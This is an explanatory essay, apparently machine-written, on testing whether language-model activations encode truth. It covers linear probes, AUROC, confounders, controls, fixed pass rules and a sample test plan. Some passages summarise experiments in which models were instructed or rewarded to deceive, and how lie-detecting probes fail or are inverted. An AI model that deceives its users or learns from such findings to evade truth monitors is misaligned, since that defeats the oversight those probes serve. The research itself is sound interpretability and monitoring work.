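# Stress-testing the claim that a language model represents truth

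## What it means to say that a language model represents truth

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. It computes many intermediate numbers, called activations (defined more exactly below), to make each prediction. Since 2022, several groups of researchers have reported that these numbers differ systematically between true and false statements. The truth-representation claim is that a model's activations encode whether a statement is true. Most versions add that one direction in the space of activations separates true statements from false ones, so a very simple classifier can find it. The claim matters mainly because models sometimes output falsehoods. If the claim holds, people could look for those falsehoods inside the model without relying on its output. A stress test of the claim changes the statements, their wording or their setting, and measures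 whether the activations still separate true from false.

### One sentence on its way through a model

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) gives "The city of Paris is in France." as an example of its easiest task. The model first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Here there is roughly one token for each word and one for the full stop. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, the list at one token can take in information from earlier tokens but not later ones, and the layer adds its result to the list instead of replacing it. This running total is called the residual stream, and an activation is the list at one token after one layer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the paper's main model, has 32 layers and lists of 4,096 numbers, so a sentence of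 eight tokens yields 256 activations.

Studies of truth usually keep only the activations at the last token. In the statement "Paris is in France.", the model has not yet processed the name of the country at "Paris", so the activations there could not mark the statement as true. The full stop comes last, so its activation can hold information about the whole sentence.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a label, here true or false, from activations. Poulis and colleagues subtract the average activation μ of the training sentences from each activation h and then fit a logistic probe:

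$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h-\mu)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here w is a list of 4,096 weights. The dot product multiplies each number in the centred activation by its weight and adds up the results. A sum of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, a sum of 0 gives 0.5, and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. We can also picture w as an arrow in 4,096-dimensional space, with the sum growing as the centred activation lies further along the arrow. This arrow is called the truth direction, and each layer has its own.

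A non-linear classifier would often fit the labels better than a linear probe, but its flexibility is a drawback here. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) explains that such a classifier can reach high accuracy through a complicated boundary that corresponds to no direction in the residual stream. A linear probe succeeds only if a flat boundary already separates the two classes.

The usual score for a probe is its AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the probe gives a random true statement a higher score than a random false one:

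$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr\big[p(\text{true statement}) > p(\text{false statement})\big]$$

An AUROC of 1 means that the probe ranks every true statement above every false one, and 0.5 is chance. An AUROC of 0 means that it ranks every false statement above every true one, so reversing the sign of its scores would give an AUROC of 1. AUROC depends only on the ranking. If a probe gave every true statement 0.99 and every false one 0.95, it would have an AUROC of 1 but would still classify every statement as true at a cut-off of 0.5.

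### Where the claim came from

An early method needed no labels at all. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, reasoned that truth has a logical structure that few other features share: a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Their contrast-consistent search (CCS) takes a yes-no question, such as whether Paris is in France, and writes it out once with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and once with "No" (x⁻). It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from the first and the average "No" activation from the second, which removes the uninteresting difference that the two texts end in different words. Then it fits a probe that makes the following quantity small:

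$$\big[p(x^+) - (1-p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1. Assigning 0.5 to both would satisfy that term, so the second term penalizes this answer. The total loss is 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.5, but only 0.0025 for 0.95 and 0.05. The reverse, 0.05 and 0.95, has the same low loss, so CCS sorts answers into two groups without determining which group is true. In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy.

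Over ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly, with a threshold that balanced the two answers, gave 67.2%, and a logistic probe with access to the labels gave 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one in prompts for one model, UnifiedQA, the accuracy of its outputs fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model seemed to retain knowledge that its outputs no longer showed. But they also note that correctly answered questions in the same place had a qualitatively similar effect on the models, so the unusual prompt may have caused the drop, rather than the wrong answers.

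The formula has no term for truth, though. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS implicitly assumes that once it has removed the most prominent difference within the pairs, the next most prominent one is knowledge, which it may not be. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) summarises a proof by Farquhar and colleagues that for any CCS probe there is an arbitrary probe with an identical loss.

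Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used labels instead. They collected 6,084 statements on six topics (cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts), trained a classifier on a model's activations for five topics and tested it on the sixth. With the best layer of each model, average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA2-7b. The same kind of classifier reached only 54% on sentence embeddings from BERT, an older language model, so BERT's encoding of the wording was not enough to identify true statements reliably. Accuracy varied widely by topic. For LLaMA2-7b, it was 92% on cities and 69% on chemical elements. Because the classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, the study found information about truth in the activations but did not identify a truth direction.

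Azaria and Mitchell suggest that a language model might represent truth because doing so helps it predict the next words. A text that says "The sun orbits the Earth" is more likely to go on to call this a misconception than one that says the Earth orbits the sun, which may well move on to other planets. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates a related idea in a one-layer toy model, trained on data in which true statements appear alongside other true statements and false ones alongside false. The model first memorised individual facts and only much later came to separate true from false along a linear boundary, which lowered its prediction error. The paper also reports a matching pattern in pretrained language models. This is one way a truth direction can arise, but in large models it may have arisen in other ways.

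### *The Geometry of Truth*

Marks and Tegmark (2023) make the fullest early case for a truth direction in *The Geometry of Truth*. They wanted to know whether models have one representation of truth across different subjects and sentence structures, so they kept the statements easy. Their curated datasets contain statements about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means in English, and which of two numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine is larger. Other datasets negate the city and translation statements with "not", or join two city statements with "and" or "or". They drew countries for the false city statements at the same rate as in the true ones, so that a sentence ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than any other. They also tested on three messier datasets from earlier work.

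Marks and Tegmark also prepared for the objection that the model might represent only probability, which it certainly does represent, and not truth, since true sentences tend to be probable. The log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to a statement correlated with its truth at r = 0.85 in the city data and 0.95 in the translation data. In the negated versions, the correlations were −0.63 and −0.89, because "France" is the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" but makes the sentence false. As a further control, they built a set of 10,000 non-factual texts that ended in either the model's most likely next token or its hundredth most likely.

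To find which activations to probe, they swapped activations between two prompts that differed only in a city name ("Chicago" or "Toronto", each followed by "is in Canada") and observed how the model's output of TRUE or FALSE changed. Activations over the last word and the full stop of the statement affected the output, so they built their probes from those activations. One very simple probe, which they call mass-mean probing, subtracts the average activation of the false statements from the average activation of the true ones and uses the difference as the direction.

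Marks and Tegmark then tested transfer by training probes on one dataset and applying them to the others. For the 13-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, probes trained on the number comparisons ("larger than" and "smaller than" together) classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly, whichever training method they used. Number comparisons and Spanish translations have little in common apart from truth, so this is strong evidence against a purely topical explanation. Probes trained on the likelihood control did well on the translations but worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability diverge, so likelihood alone cannot explain the results.

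The grouping of number comparisons changed with model size. In the 7-billion-parameter model, they clustered by surface features such as the presence of the word "eighty". In the 13-billion model, true and false comparisons separated, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". The two directions aligned only in the 70-billion model. This pattern is the basis for the qualified conclusion that models linearly represent the truth of factual statements "at sufficient scale". The comparison covers three sizes of a single model family from 2023.

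A direction can separate true sentences from false ones without affecting what the model does. To test whether a direction has an effect, Marks and Tegmark added a probe's direction to the activations of false Spanish translations, subtracted it from those of true ones, and measured how far the model's TRUE or FALSE answer shifted. A score of 0 means no effect, and a score of 1 means that the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones, or the reverse.

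| Source of the direction | Method | 13B, false→true | 13B, true→false | 70B, false→true | 70B, true→false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negated cities | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negated cities | Logistic | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Both number comparisons | Mass-mean | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
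| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

The top row is impressive because a direction from sentences about cities nearly reverses verdicts about Spanish vocabulary. The rest of the table is harder to interpret. The mass-mean and logistic truth probes classified the translations about equally well but had very different effects on the 13-billion-parameter model, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether the model uses its direction. A direction from text unrelated to facts also moved that model's verdicts, by 0.70 and 0.54. Marks and Tegmark suspect that the strong link between truth and probability in the translation data is responsible, but leave the question open. A successful intervention shows that a direction influences the verdict, but not that the direction stands for truth.

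### Statements, answers and what the model outputs

All of this concerns the truth of statements in the model's input. Whether the model's own answers are correct is a separate question, studied in parallel research. Marks and Tegmark explicitly exclude it with their definition, under which "What country is Paris in? France" has no truth value. They also distinguish truth from compliance with instructions. If a prompt asks for a wrong answer and the text continues "Paris is in Egypt", the continuation follows the instruction but is false.

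Azaria and Mitchell tested their classifier on both prepared statements and 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had generated. It did worse on the generated sentences, partly because they are less clearly true or false. For example, all three human judges marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, although it is true in winter. The best layer reached 64% accuracy at the ordinary cut-off, with an AUROC of 0.76. A cut-off chosen on a separate portion of the generated sentences raised accuracy to 71%.

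Probes also differ from methods that use the model's output, the best known of which is P(True), from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The prompt contains a question and a proposed answer, followed by the options "(A) True" and "(B) False" for that answer. P(True) is the probability that the model assigns to option (A), so the method needs no access to activations. For a model with 52 billion parameters, these probabilities closely matched the frequency of correct answers when the answers came from existing multiple-choice tests. When the model judged its own answers without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) tended to be near 50% and was poorly calibrated.

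The case for probing a model's activations instead of asking it whether a statement is true rests on the higher accuracy of probes. On Azaria and Mitchell's statements, few-shot prompting of OPT-6.7b, with labelled examples in the prompt, was 54% accurate, while their classifier on the same model's activations was 71% accurate. But OPT-6.7b is a small model that answers the question poorly, so this gap is little evidence about models that answer it well. It also matters which token's activations are probed. Marks and Tegmark found that when a prompt asks for TRUE or FALSE, the activations at its last token directly encode the answer the model is about to give, so a probe there would largely detect the model's upcoming output.

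### Why a near-perfect score is not enough

"The city of Paris is in France" is true, and "The city of Paris is in Japan" is false. The true sentence is also more probable as text, it names two things that often occur together, nearly everyone believes it, and nobody disputes it. A probe that tracked any one of these properties would rank the two sentences correctly, and would do the same for most other cities. A confounder is a property like these, which accompanies truth in the training data and which a probe may track instead. Marks and Tegmark addressed likelihood but acknowledge that they cannot distinguish truth from "commonly believed", because every statement in their curated data is uncontroversial.

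If a confounder matches truth on every training example, fitting the probe more carefully will not separate the two. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) argues formally that when two properties give identical labels, training a probe for either one is the same optimisation, with the same result and the same scores. Its experiments use ally trials, where the answer prescribed for the model is the true one, and rival trials, where it is the opposite. A probe fitted only on ally trials scored an AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials, which is almost complete inversion, while a probe fitted on both kinds scored 1.000. Truth could therefore be decoded from the activations, but the ally trials alone did not distinguish it from the prescribed answer.

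A test set can have the same problem. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.98 for its own probe on replies that a model gave either as itself or while playing a character with false beliefs. The paper also notes that, in this data, the instructions at the start of each prompt perfectly predict whether the reply is true.

This problem could affect even the Paris sentence. Poulis and colleagues found that probes on such statements are nearly perfect from the fourth of the 32 layers onward, but between layers 4 and 10 the same probes almost always score false negated statements above true ones. Testing ten thousand more cities in the same template would not have revealed this, because the true country is always also the one closely associated with the city.

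## Stating the claim and choosing the comparisons

"The model represents truth" can mean several things, and one experiment rarely tests them all. It helps to split the statement into four claims, ordered from weakest to strongest.

The weakest version of the claim, decodability, is that a probe can separate true statements from false ones on a given dataset. If this is true, a probe trained on part of the data should score well on the rest, and better than a classifier given only the text. A probe that scores no better than the text classifier is evidence against decodability. The failure of a linear probe is only limited evidence against it, because a non-linear probe or a probe on another layer might still succeed.

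Under the one-direction claim, the same direction separates true from false statements across many kinds of data. If so, a probe trained on statements about cities will work unchanged on statements about, say, chemistry. If that probe fails on chemistry while a probe trained on chemistry succeeds, the claim is false for chemistry. Nobody can test every kind of statement, so a researcher making the claim should list the kinds it covers.

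The use claim is that the model relies on the direction when it computes its output. If so, shifting the activations along the direction should change the output as a change in truth value would. It is evidence against the claim if the shift has no effect, or if shifts in arbitrary directions have the same effect. A high probe score does not establish use. In the ally-and-rival experiments of *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a probe trained on both kinds of trial had a perfect AUROC, but adding its direction to the activations of a model rewarded for deceiving rivals made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. In a model that only had instructions to deceive, shifting along the direction from a probe trained on both kinds of trial varied the rate of truthful answers from 0.365 to 0.524 on trials where the secret bit was 1. The direction from the ally-only probe, which was far worse at ranking true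 and false, varied that rate from 0.161 to 0.929.

The strongest claim, the belief claim, is that the direction works enough like a belief to be called one. Anyone making this claim therefore needs some account of what a belief has to do.

### Four standards for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards, each a matter of degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They want a representation that plays the role of a belief inside the model and that people can measure and interpret.

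Accuracy means that the decoded beliefs are mostly true on subjects where we would expect the model to have true beliefs. We require it because beliefs are worth attributing to a model if they help explain why it performs well, and false beliefs would not. Herrmann and Levinstein considered asking for reasonable beliefs instead, since a model trained on falsehoods might reasonably believe them, but reasonableness is much harder to test. Testing accuracy requires settled facts, which rules out "humans have free will" and many other statements on which we would most like to know the model's view. On settled facts, truth also coincides with properties such as "true and easy to verify online", so accuracy alone is not enough to identify a belief.

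Coherence requires a method's verdicts to be roughly consistent, including across rewordings such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". It also requires a method that works for two statements to work for the statement that joins them with "and". Theories of rational belief generally require coherence, and in practice a measurement that changes with trivial rewording is unreliable. Coherence can be tested without an answer key. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but it must be one or the other. However, many properties other than truth are also coherent. Herrmann and Levinstein's examples include being believed by most Westerners.

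Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. Reversing the direction for some subjects would count as using a different method. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement. A model might track truth piecemeal, but then nobody could read off its beliefs on a new subject, which is the main reason people want a probe. A failure is therefore relative to current techniques, and a better theory of where to look could recover a useful kind of uniformity.

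The use criterion requires the model to rely on the representation as it would on a belief. Suppose someone asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple into the rain. If we push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, it should become more likely to recommend the newspaper. Herrmann and Levinstein count Marks and Tegmark's intervention, which changed TRUE and FALSE verdicts, as evidence of this kind. Wider tests are difficult because the expected effect depends on what the model is doing. For example, accurate beliefs would help both a truthful model and a deceptive one, but the two would produce different text.

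A claim about belief holds only if the same direction meets all four standards. A direction can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree, so whoever makes the claim also has to say how much of each is enough.

### Transferred and retrained probes

Suppose a probe trained on city statements has an AUROC of 0.99 on other city statements but 0.60 on a new target set. The model may not represent truth in the new statements, or it may represent truth along a different direction. The transferred probe's score is consistent with both explanations, but we can usually tell them apart by retraining the probe on one part of the target set and testing it on another.

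In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) retrain their probes because, they argue, transfer tests the practical value of a trained probe but not how generally the model can apply its knowledge. A claim about a single direction does depend on transfer, however, so it is best to run both the original and the retrained probe on the same test statements.

| Transferred probe | Retrained probe | What the combination means |
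|---|---|---|
| High | High | The source direction also works on the target set. This supports the one-direction claim for these data, unless a confounder accompanies truth in both sets. |
| Low | High | Truth is decodable on the target set, but not with the source probe. The one-direction claim fails here and the decodability claim survives. |
| Low | Low | There is no evidence that truth is linearly decodable at this layer and token. The model may not know the facts, or the retrained probe may have had too few examples. |
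| High | Low | The transferred probe shows that a linear boundary exists, so the retraining went wrong. It may have had too few examples or learned a misleading feature. |

If a "low" score is near 0 and not near 0.5, the results should report it as an inversion.

Something similar to the last row happened in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. The experiment gave Llama-3.1-8B fifteen different system prompts, which are instructions placed before a conversation. A probe trained under one prompt and applied unchanged to the other fourteen had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000 for truth on rival trials. Probes retrained for each prompt ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. Under one prompt, the unchanged probe scored 0.986 and the retrained probe scored 0.080 on the same trials, although both were perfectly accurate on held-out ally trials. The retrained probes had learned only from ally trials, where truth and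 the prescribed answer coincide, so each retraining could produce a probe that tracked the prescribed answer instead of truth.

Transferred probes can mislead in the opposite direction. When the same paper moved probes from a task in which the prompt states the secret bit to one in which the model has to infer it, AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while retrained probes reached 1.000. (The two figures come from different subsets of the trials.)

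Two low scores can also reflect the data. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, demonstrates this with small models trained on a statistical task in which he could calculate how well anyone could possibly predict the probe's target. He places each score between a floor, which simple features of the input already achieve, and a ceiling, the best that the full input allows:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

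After a distribution shift, the probe's score (here R², the share of variance explained) fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so U, the score's relative position between floor and ceiling, went from 0.78 to 0.82. The probe was recovering as large a share of the available information as before. For statements about the world, nobody can calculate the ceiling, and Garg sets it to 1. Wrong labels and ambiguous statements would lower the actual ceiling, so researchers should check for both before attributing a low score to the model.

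### Controls

A shuffled-label control is the same probe trained on randomly reassigned "true" and "false" labels. Its AUROC on held-out data should be near 0.5, and repeated shuffles show how far chance alone can move it. If the procedure also picks the best of 32 layers by test score, doing the same with shuffled labels shows how much that selection inflates the score. The control can't detect confounders, because shuffling breaks the labels' link to confounders as well as to truth.

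A control task keeps some structure in the random labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it fixed wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. They call the gap between real and control accuracy "selectivity". A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's, because the network learned the random labels almost as well.

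*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such controls bear little resemblance to language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but the control gives it the same label every time, which favours probes that only memorise. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a variant that suits truth data better. Its probes could have succeeded by recognising where in a chain of reasoning an activation came from, so it shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. In a truth test, we can shuffle labels among statements about the same subject. If statements about companies are true more often than statements about cities, the shuffled data keep that imbalance, so a probe that has only learned to recognise companies will do no better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

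A text-only classifier tests how well a statement's truth label can be predicted from its wording. Garg trained such classifiers on words and fragments of words from Marks and Tegmark's datasets. Accuracy was 0.46 on the city statements, around chance, but 0.99 on "larger than" and 0.97 on "smaller than". A probe trained and tested within either of these number sets therefore provides almost no evidence about truth. When trained on both number sets and tested on Spanish translations, the text classifier scored 0.49 and the published probes scored 0.97, so this comparison does not undermine Marks and Tegmark's most striking result. When trained on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than", the text classifier scored 0.00 and the probe on the 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.07. A classifier can learn that "larger than" sentences are usually true when they open with a big number, and this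 rule gives the wrong answer for "smaller than". The opposed truth directions that Marks and Tegmark found in that model could therefore come from the number words alone.

Popular benchmarks have similar leaks. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reached an AUROC of 0.715 with six features such as the number of negations and the length of the answer. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations beat features of the prompt by at most about 3 percentage points at predicting whether an answer would be correct, which is within the noise. But a text-only classifier cannot detect a confounder such as likelihood, because it has no factual knowledge. To test for that kind of confounder, the tester needs data where it does not track truth.

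At the embedding layer, before the model has done any computation, the last token's activation depends only on which token it is. If all statements end in a full stop, these activations are identical, so the probe has to score exactly 0.5. Any other score points to a bug or to statements with different endings.

Comparing a probe with the model's own output probabilities shows whether the probe adds anything to asking the model directly. Haller and colleagues tested one such baseline, P(True), on Azaria and Mitchell's statements, with six worked examples in the prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, P(True) and both kinds of probe all reached AUROCs of at least 0.96. The large advantage that Azaria and Mitchell found for their classifier over prompting OPT-6.7b has therefore mostly disappeared, and anyone claiming that activations reveal more than outputs needs harder data.

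Finally, related items must stay on the same side of the split between training and test data. Garg's text classifier scored only 0.35 when he trained it on cities and tested it on negated cities. The negated set repeats every city and country with the opposite label, and the classifier had memorised each pair's label. If the test set had reworded the statements instead of negating them, the memorised labels would have been right and inflated the score. A related problem arises with TruthfulQA, which has about seven answers per question. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) notes that treating these answers as independent makes confidence intervals too narrow.

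### Choices to make before seeing the target scores

If a tester tries all 32 layers on the target set and reports the best one, the score will be partly luck. The effect is often small when source and target are alike. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), picking the peak layer raised accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. Under a distribution shift, picking the best layer can change the conclusion. Poulis and colleagues found probes that inverted on negated statements in early layers but worked on them in the middle layers. A tester who chose the layer by its score on negated statements would report a middle layer and omit the inversion.

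Choosing the layer on source data avoids this but may pick a poor layer, because the probes of Poulis and colleagues were nearly perfect on source data even in the layers where they inverted. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the earliest layer with the best cross-validated score on its training data. On the data of Poulis and colleagues, that rule could easily select an inverted layer. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* reports a similar problem: validation selected layers 4 and 5 for two probes, which then separated most test sets weakly, so the paper also reports results for later layers. *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection* (2026) averages validation scores over several source datasets and then fixes the layer. Training on one source set and validating on another would be stricter still,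 because it would expose layers that do not transfer, without using the target set.

Retraining a probe requires labels from the target set, so that set needs separate parts for training, choosing settings and testing. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, keeps its test part out of training, calibration and layer selection.

The same rule applies to the token. *The Truth Was Never Gone* points out that "third from the end" falls in different parts of the prompt for Llama and Gemma models, so it is a poor description. A threshold matters only for accuracy. If the tester adjusts it with labelled target statements, the transferred probe has changed, and its accuracy needs a separate line in the results.

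Prompts and processing steps are easier to overlook. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied directions that supposedly show whether a model recognises an evaluation, computed as differences between average activations, as in mass-mean probing. Across 36 pairs of prompts, the correlation between probe score and model size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939 for the same four models. Processing choices that published descriptions leave open accounted for 27.5% of the variance in scores, far more than differences between models. Noël did not test truth directions, but computing them this way leaves the same choices open.

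### Pass rules fixed in advance

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, wrote down their pass rules, which they call gates, before running the study. They tested five Qwen2.5 models on six sets of questions, which gives 30 combinations. Their probes predicted whether ten sampled answers to a question would disagree with each other, not whether an answer was true, but the rules would suit a truth probe equally well. To pass, a probe had to do the following on data outside its training set:

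- reach an AUROC of at least 0.65 at some depth in the model
- beat 20 runs with shuffled labels
- beat a text-only classifier that saw the prompt
- score between 0.40 and 0.60 at the embedding layer.

Qwen2.5-7B-Base failed the last condition on the hardest mathematics problems, scoring 0.634 at the embedding layer, so Ghosh and colleagues dropped that combination of model and problem set. The failure probably came from the prompt format. The other four models received prompts in a chat format, which always ends with the same tokens. The base model received the raw text, so its last token could vary between questions and carry information about them. Without the rule, the researchers might have kept the result and explained the score afterwards.

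Another gate covered a comparison between the base model and its chat version. The base model's stated confidence was unusable, which left no matched questions, so the study reports that hypothesis as untested rather than false.

However, a pass rule should test the same quantity as the claim, and these rules did not. The main hypothesis was about the earliest depth at which a probe becomes informative, but a probe could pass by beating the text classifier at any depth. In a later analysis with more depths, the probe failed to beat the text classifier at that earliest depth in 12 of 24 combinations, including 9 of the 11 that involved factual recall. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge this and say that they designed the later analysis after seeing the first results.

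### A test plan for an invented claim

The plan below is for a fictional chat model with 32 layers. The cut-offs are judgement calls, useful mainly because the tester writes them down before testing.

| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| Claim | One direction separates true from false statements about where cities are and about who wrote well-known novels. |
| Source sets | City locations for training. Spanish translations and company headquarters for choosing the layer. |
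| Target set | 1,000 novels, each with its real author in one statement and a wrong author in another. Every author appears equally often in true and false statements. |
| Split | 60% of the novels for retraining, 20% for choosing settings, 20% for testing. Both statements about a novel stay together. |
| Token and layer | The full stop. The layer at which a probe trained on cities has the best average AUROC on the other two source sets. |
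| Probes | One logistic probe from the city data, unchanged, and one retrained on novels at the same layer. Both face the same test statements. |
| Pipeline checks | The average over 20 label shuffles lies within 0.05 of 0.5, and the embedding layer scores 0.5. If either check fails, find the error before looking at other scores. |
| Knowledge check | P(True) has an AUROC of at least 0.80 on the test statements. Otherwise the model may not know the authors, and two low probe scores settle nothing. |
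| Pass rule | An AUROC of at least 0.80, and at least 0.10 above a text-only classifier with the same training statements. |
| If both probes pass | The claim holds for these two subjects, pending a test in which truth and likelihood come apart. |
| If only the retrained probe passes | The claim is false. Truth is decodable for novels, but not with the city probe. Report a transferred AUROC below 0.20 as an inversion. |
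| If neither passes | Truth is not shown to be decodable for novels at this layer. Try the retrained probe at other layers, using only the 20% set aside for settings. |
| If only the transferred probe passes | Look for a fault in the retraining, starting with the number of examples. |
| Outside the plan | Whether the model uses the direction, and whether it amounts to a belief. |

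## Testing with ambiguous statements and statements that are neither true nor false

So far, the test statements have all been either true or false. Many sentences that people give a language model are neither, or nobody can find out which they are. Such sentences make good tests because their likelihood, familiarity and other confounders often don't match their truth.

### Six kinds of unsettled statement

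- A vague statement has borderline cases. "A 35-year-old is young" is neither clearly true nor clearly false, although nothing about the person's age is missing.
- An underspecified statement lacks context. *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (2023) gives the example "they voted for it", which nobody can check without knowing who "they" are and what "it" is.
- A disputed statement divides informed people, as "Zoos do more good than harm" does.
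- An unknowable statement has an answer that is out of reach. Julius Caesar's first horse either was brown or wasn't, but no record tells us which.
- A statement about an invented thing refers to nothing real. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, use "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", where neither place exists.
- A meaningless statement makes no claim at all, like Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously".

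These kinds need different labels. The statement about Caesar's horse has a truth value that we don't know, while the one about green ideas has none. The Staakess statement is debatable, since one could also call it false because there is no such city. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar distinction for questions. A question that requires dividing by zero has no answer because it breaks a formal rule, whereas a question about a passage that omits the answer could have one. The paper separates them because they need different ground truths. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) takes the stricter view that truthfulness applies only to sentences that make sense and are unambiguous.

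### What a two-class probe does with them

A two-class probe gives every sentence a truth score, even one that is neither true nor false, because its formula turns any activation into a score. Training constrains only the scores of true and false statements. If a meaningless sentence happens to produce a weighted sum of 3, the probe gives it 0.95, the same score it might give "Paris is in France".

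A score near 0.5 is also ambiguous. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that the model may be uncertain, or that the probe may separate statements poorly in that region. The pattern of scores across related statements is more informative than a single score.

If the probe tracks truth, its scores for vague statements should vary by degree. "A 20-year-old is young" should score higher than the same sentence about a 35-year-old, which should score higher than the one about a 60-year-old. If we read the scores as probabilities, the scores of mutually exclusive statements should add up to at most 1. For example, this should hold for the three statements that Caesar's first horse was entirely brown, entirely black and entirely grey.

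If the probe tracks plausibility, meaning how ordinary the described situation is, all three horses could score 0.8 and the green ideas would score near 0. Models may well encode something like this. Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026) describes research that compared activations for commonplace, improbable, impossible and nonsensical sentences in GPT-2, Llama 3.2, Gemma 2 and other models. These categories would make a useful control for a truth probe.

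It is harder to recognise a probe that tracks confidence instead of truth. Such a probe would fail on ordinary data if the model were equally confident about true and false statements. But the model may be more confident about true statements, which tend to combine familiar names, so a probe could learn to track confidence during training. It would then give low scores to most unsettled statements and to their negations, whereas the truth scores of a statement and its negation should add up to 1 unless the statement makes no claim.

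### *The Trilemma of Truth*

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad replace the two classes with three. They use K for the knowledge a model acquired in training. A statement φ is true for the model if P(φ | K) reaches a threshold ζ, false if P(¬φ | K) reaches a threshold ξ, and neither if both probabilities are below their thresholds. If both thresholds were 0.8, for example, a statement with probability 0.5 would be neither. This definition concerns the model's knowledge, so a well-documented fact counts as neither for a model that never encountered it.

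They argue that earlier probes rest on three mistaken assumptions. One is that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of a single axis, so a lack of support for a statement counts as support for its negation. Another is that the researchers' labels match what the model has learned. We label "The city of Bissau is in Congo" as false because we can check a map, but a model whose training data never mentioned Bissau has no basis for this label.

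The remaining assumption is that the last token carries the signal. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia.", the truth value is determined at "Latvia", and the model need not preserve it until the end of the text. In one example, a mean-difference probe (the mass-mean probe of Marks and Tegmark, with an adjustment for the spread of the activations) correctly scored a false statement 0.39 at its full stop, but gave it 0.95 at the question mark that ended the text.

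Their three datasets contain statements about city locations, the uses of medicines and the definitions of words. About half of the statements are negated.

| Dataset | True | False | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| City Locations | 2,768 | 2,732 | 1,752 |
| Medical Indications | 2,961 | 2,942 | 1,000 |
| Word Definitions | 2,520 | 2,480 | 3,500 |

All the statements that are neither true nor false are about invented things. To make the names, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad broke real names into short overlapping runs of letters, counted how often each run follows another, and used those frequencies to generate new names. Of 500 invented city names, 310 were absent from a geographical database. For 219 of those, a web search also found no real city with nearly the same name.

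#### Learning which tokens matter

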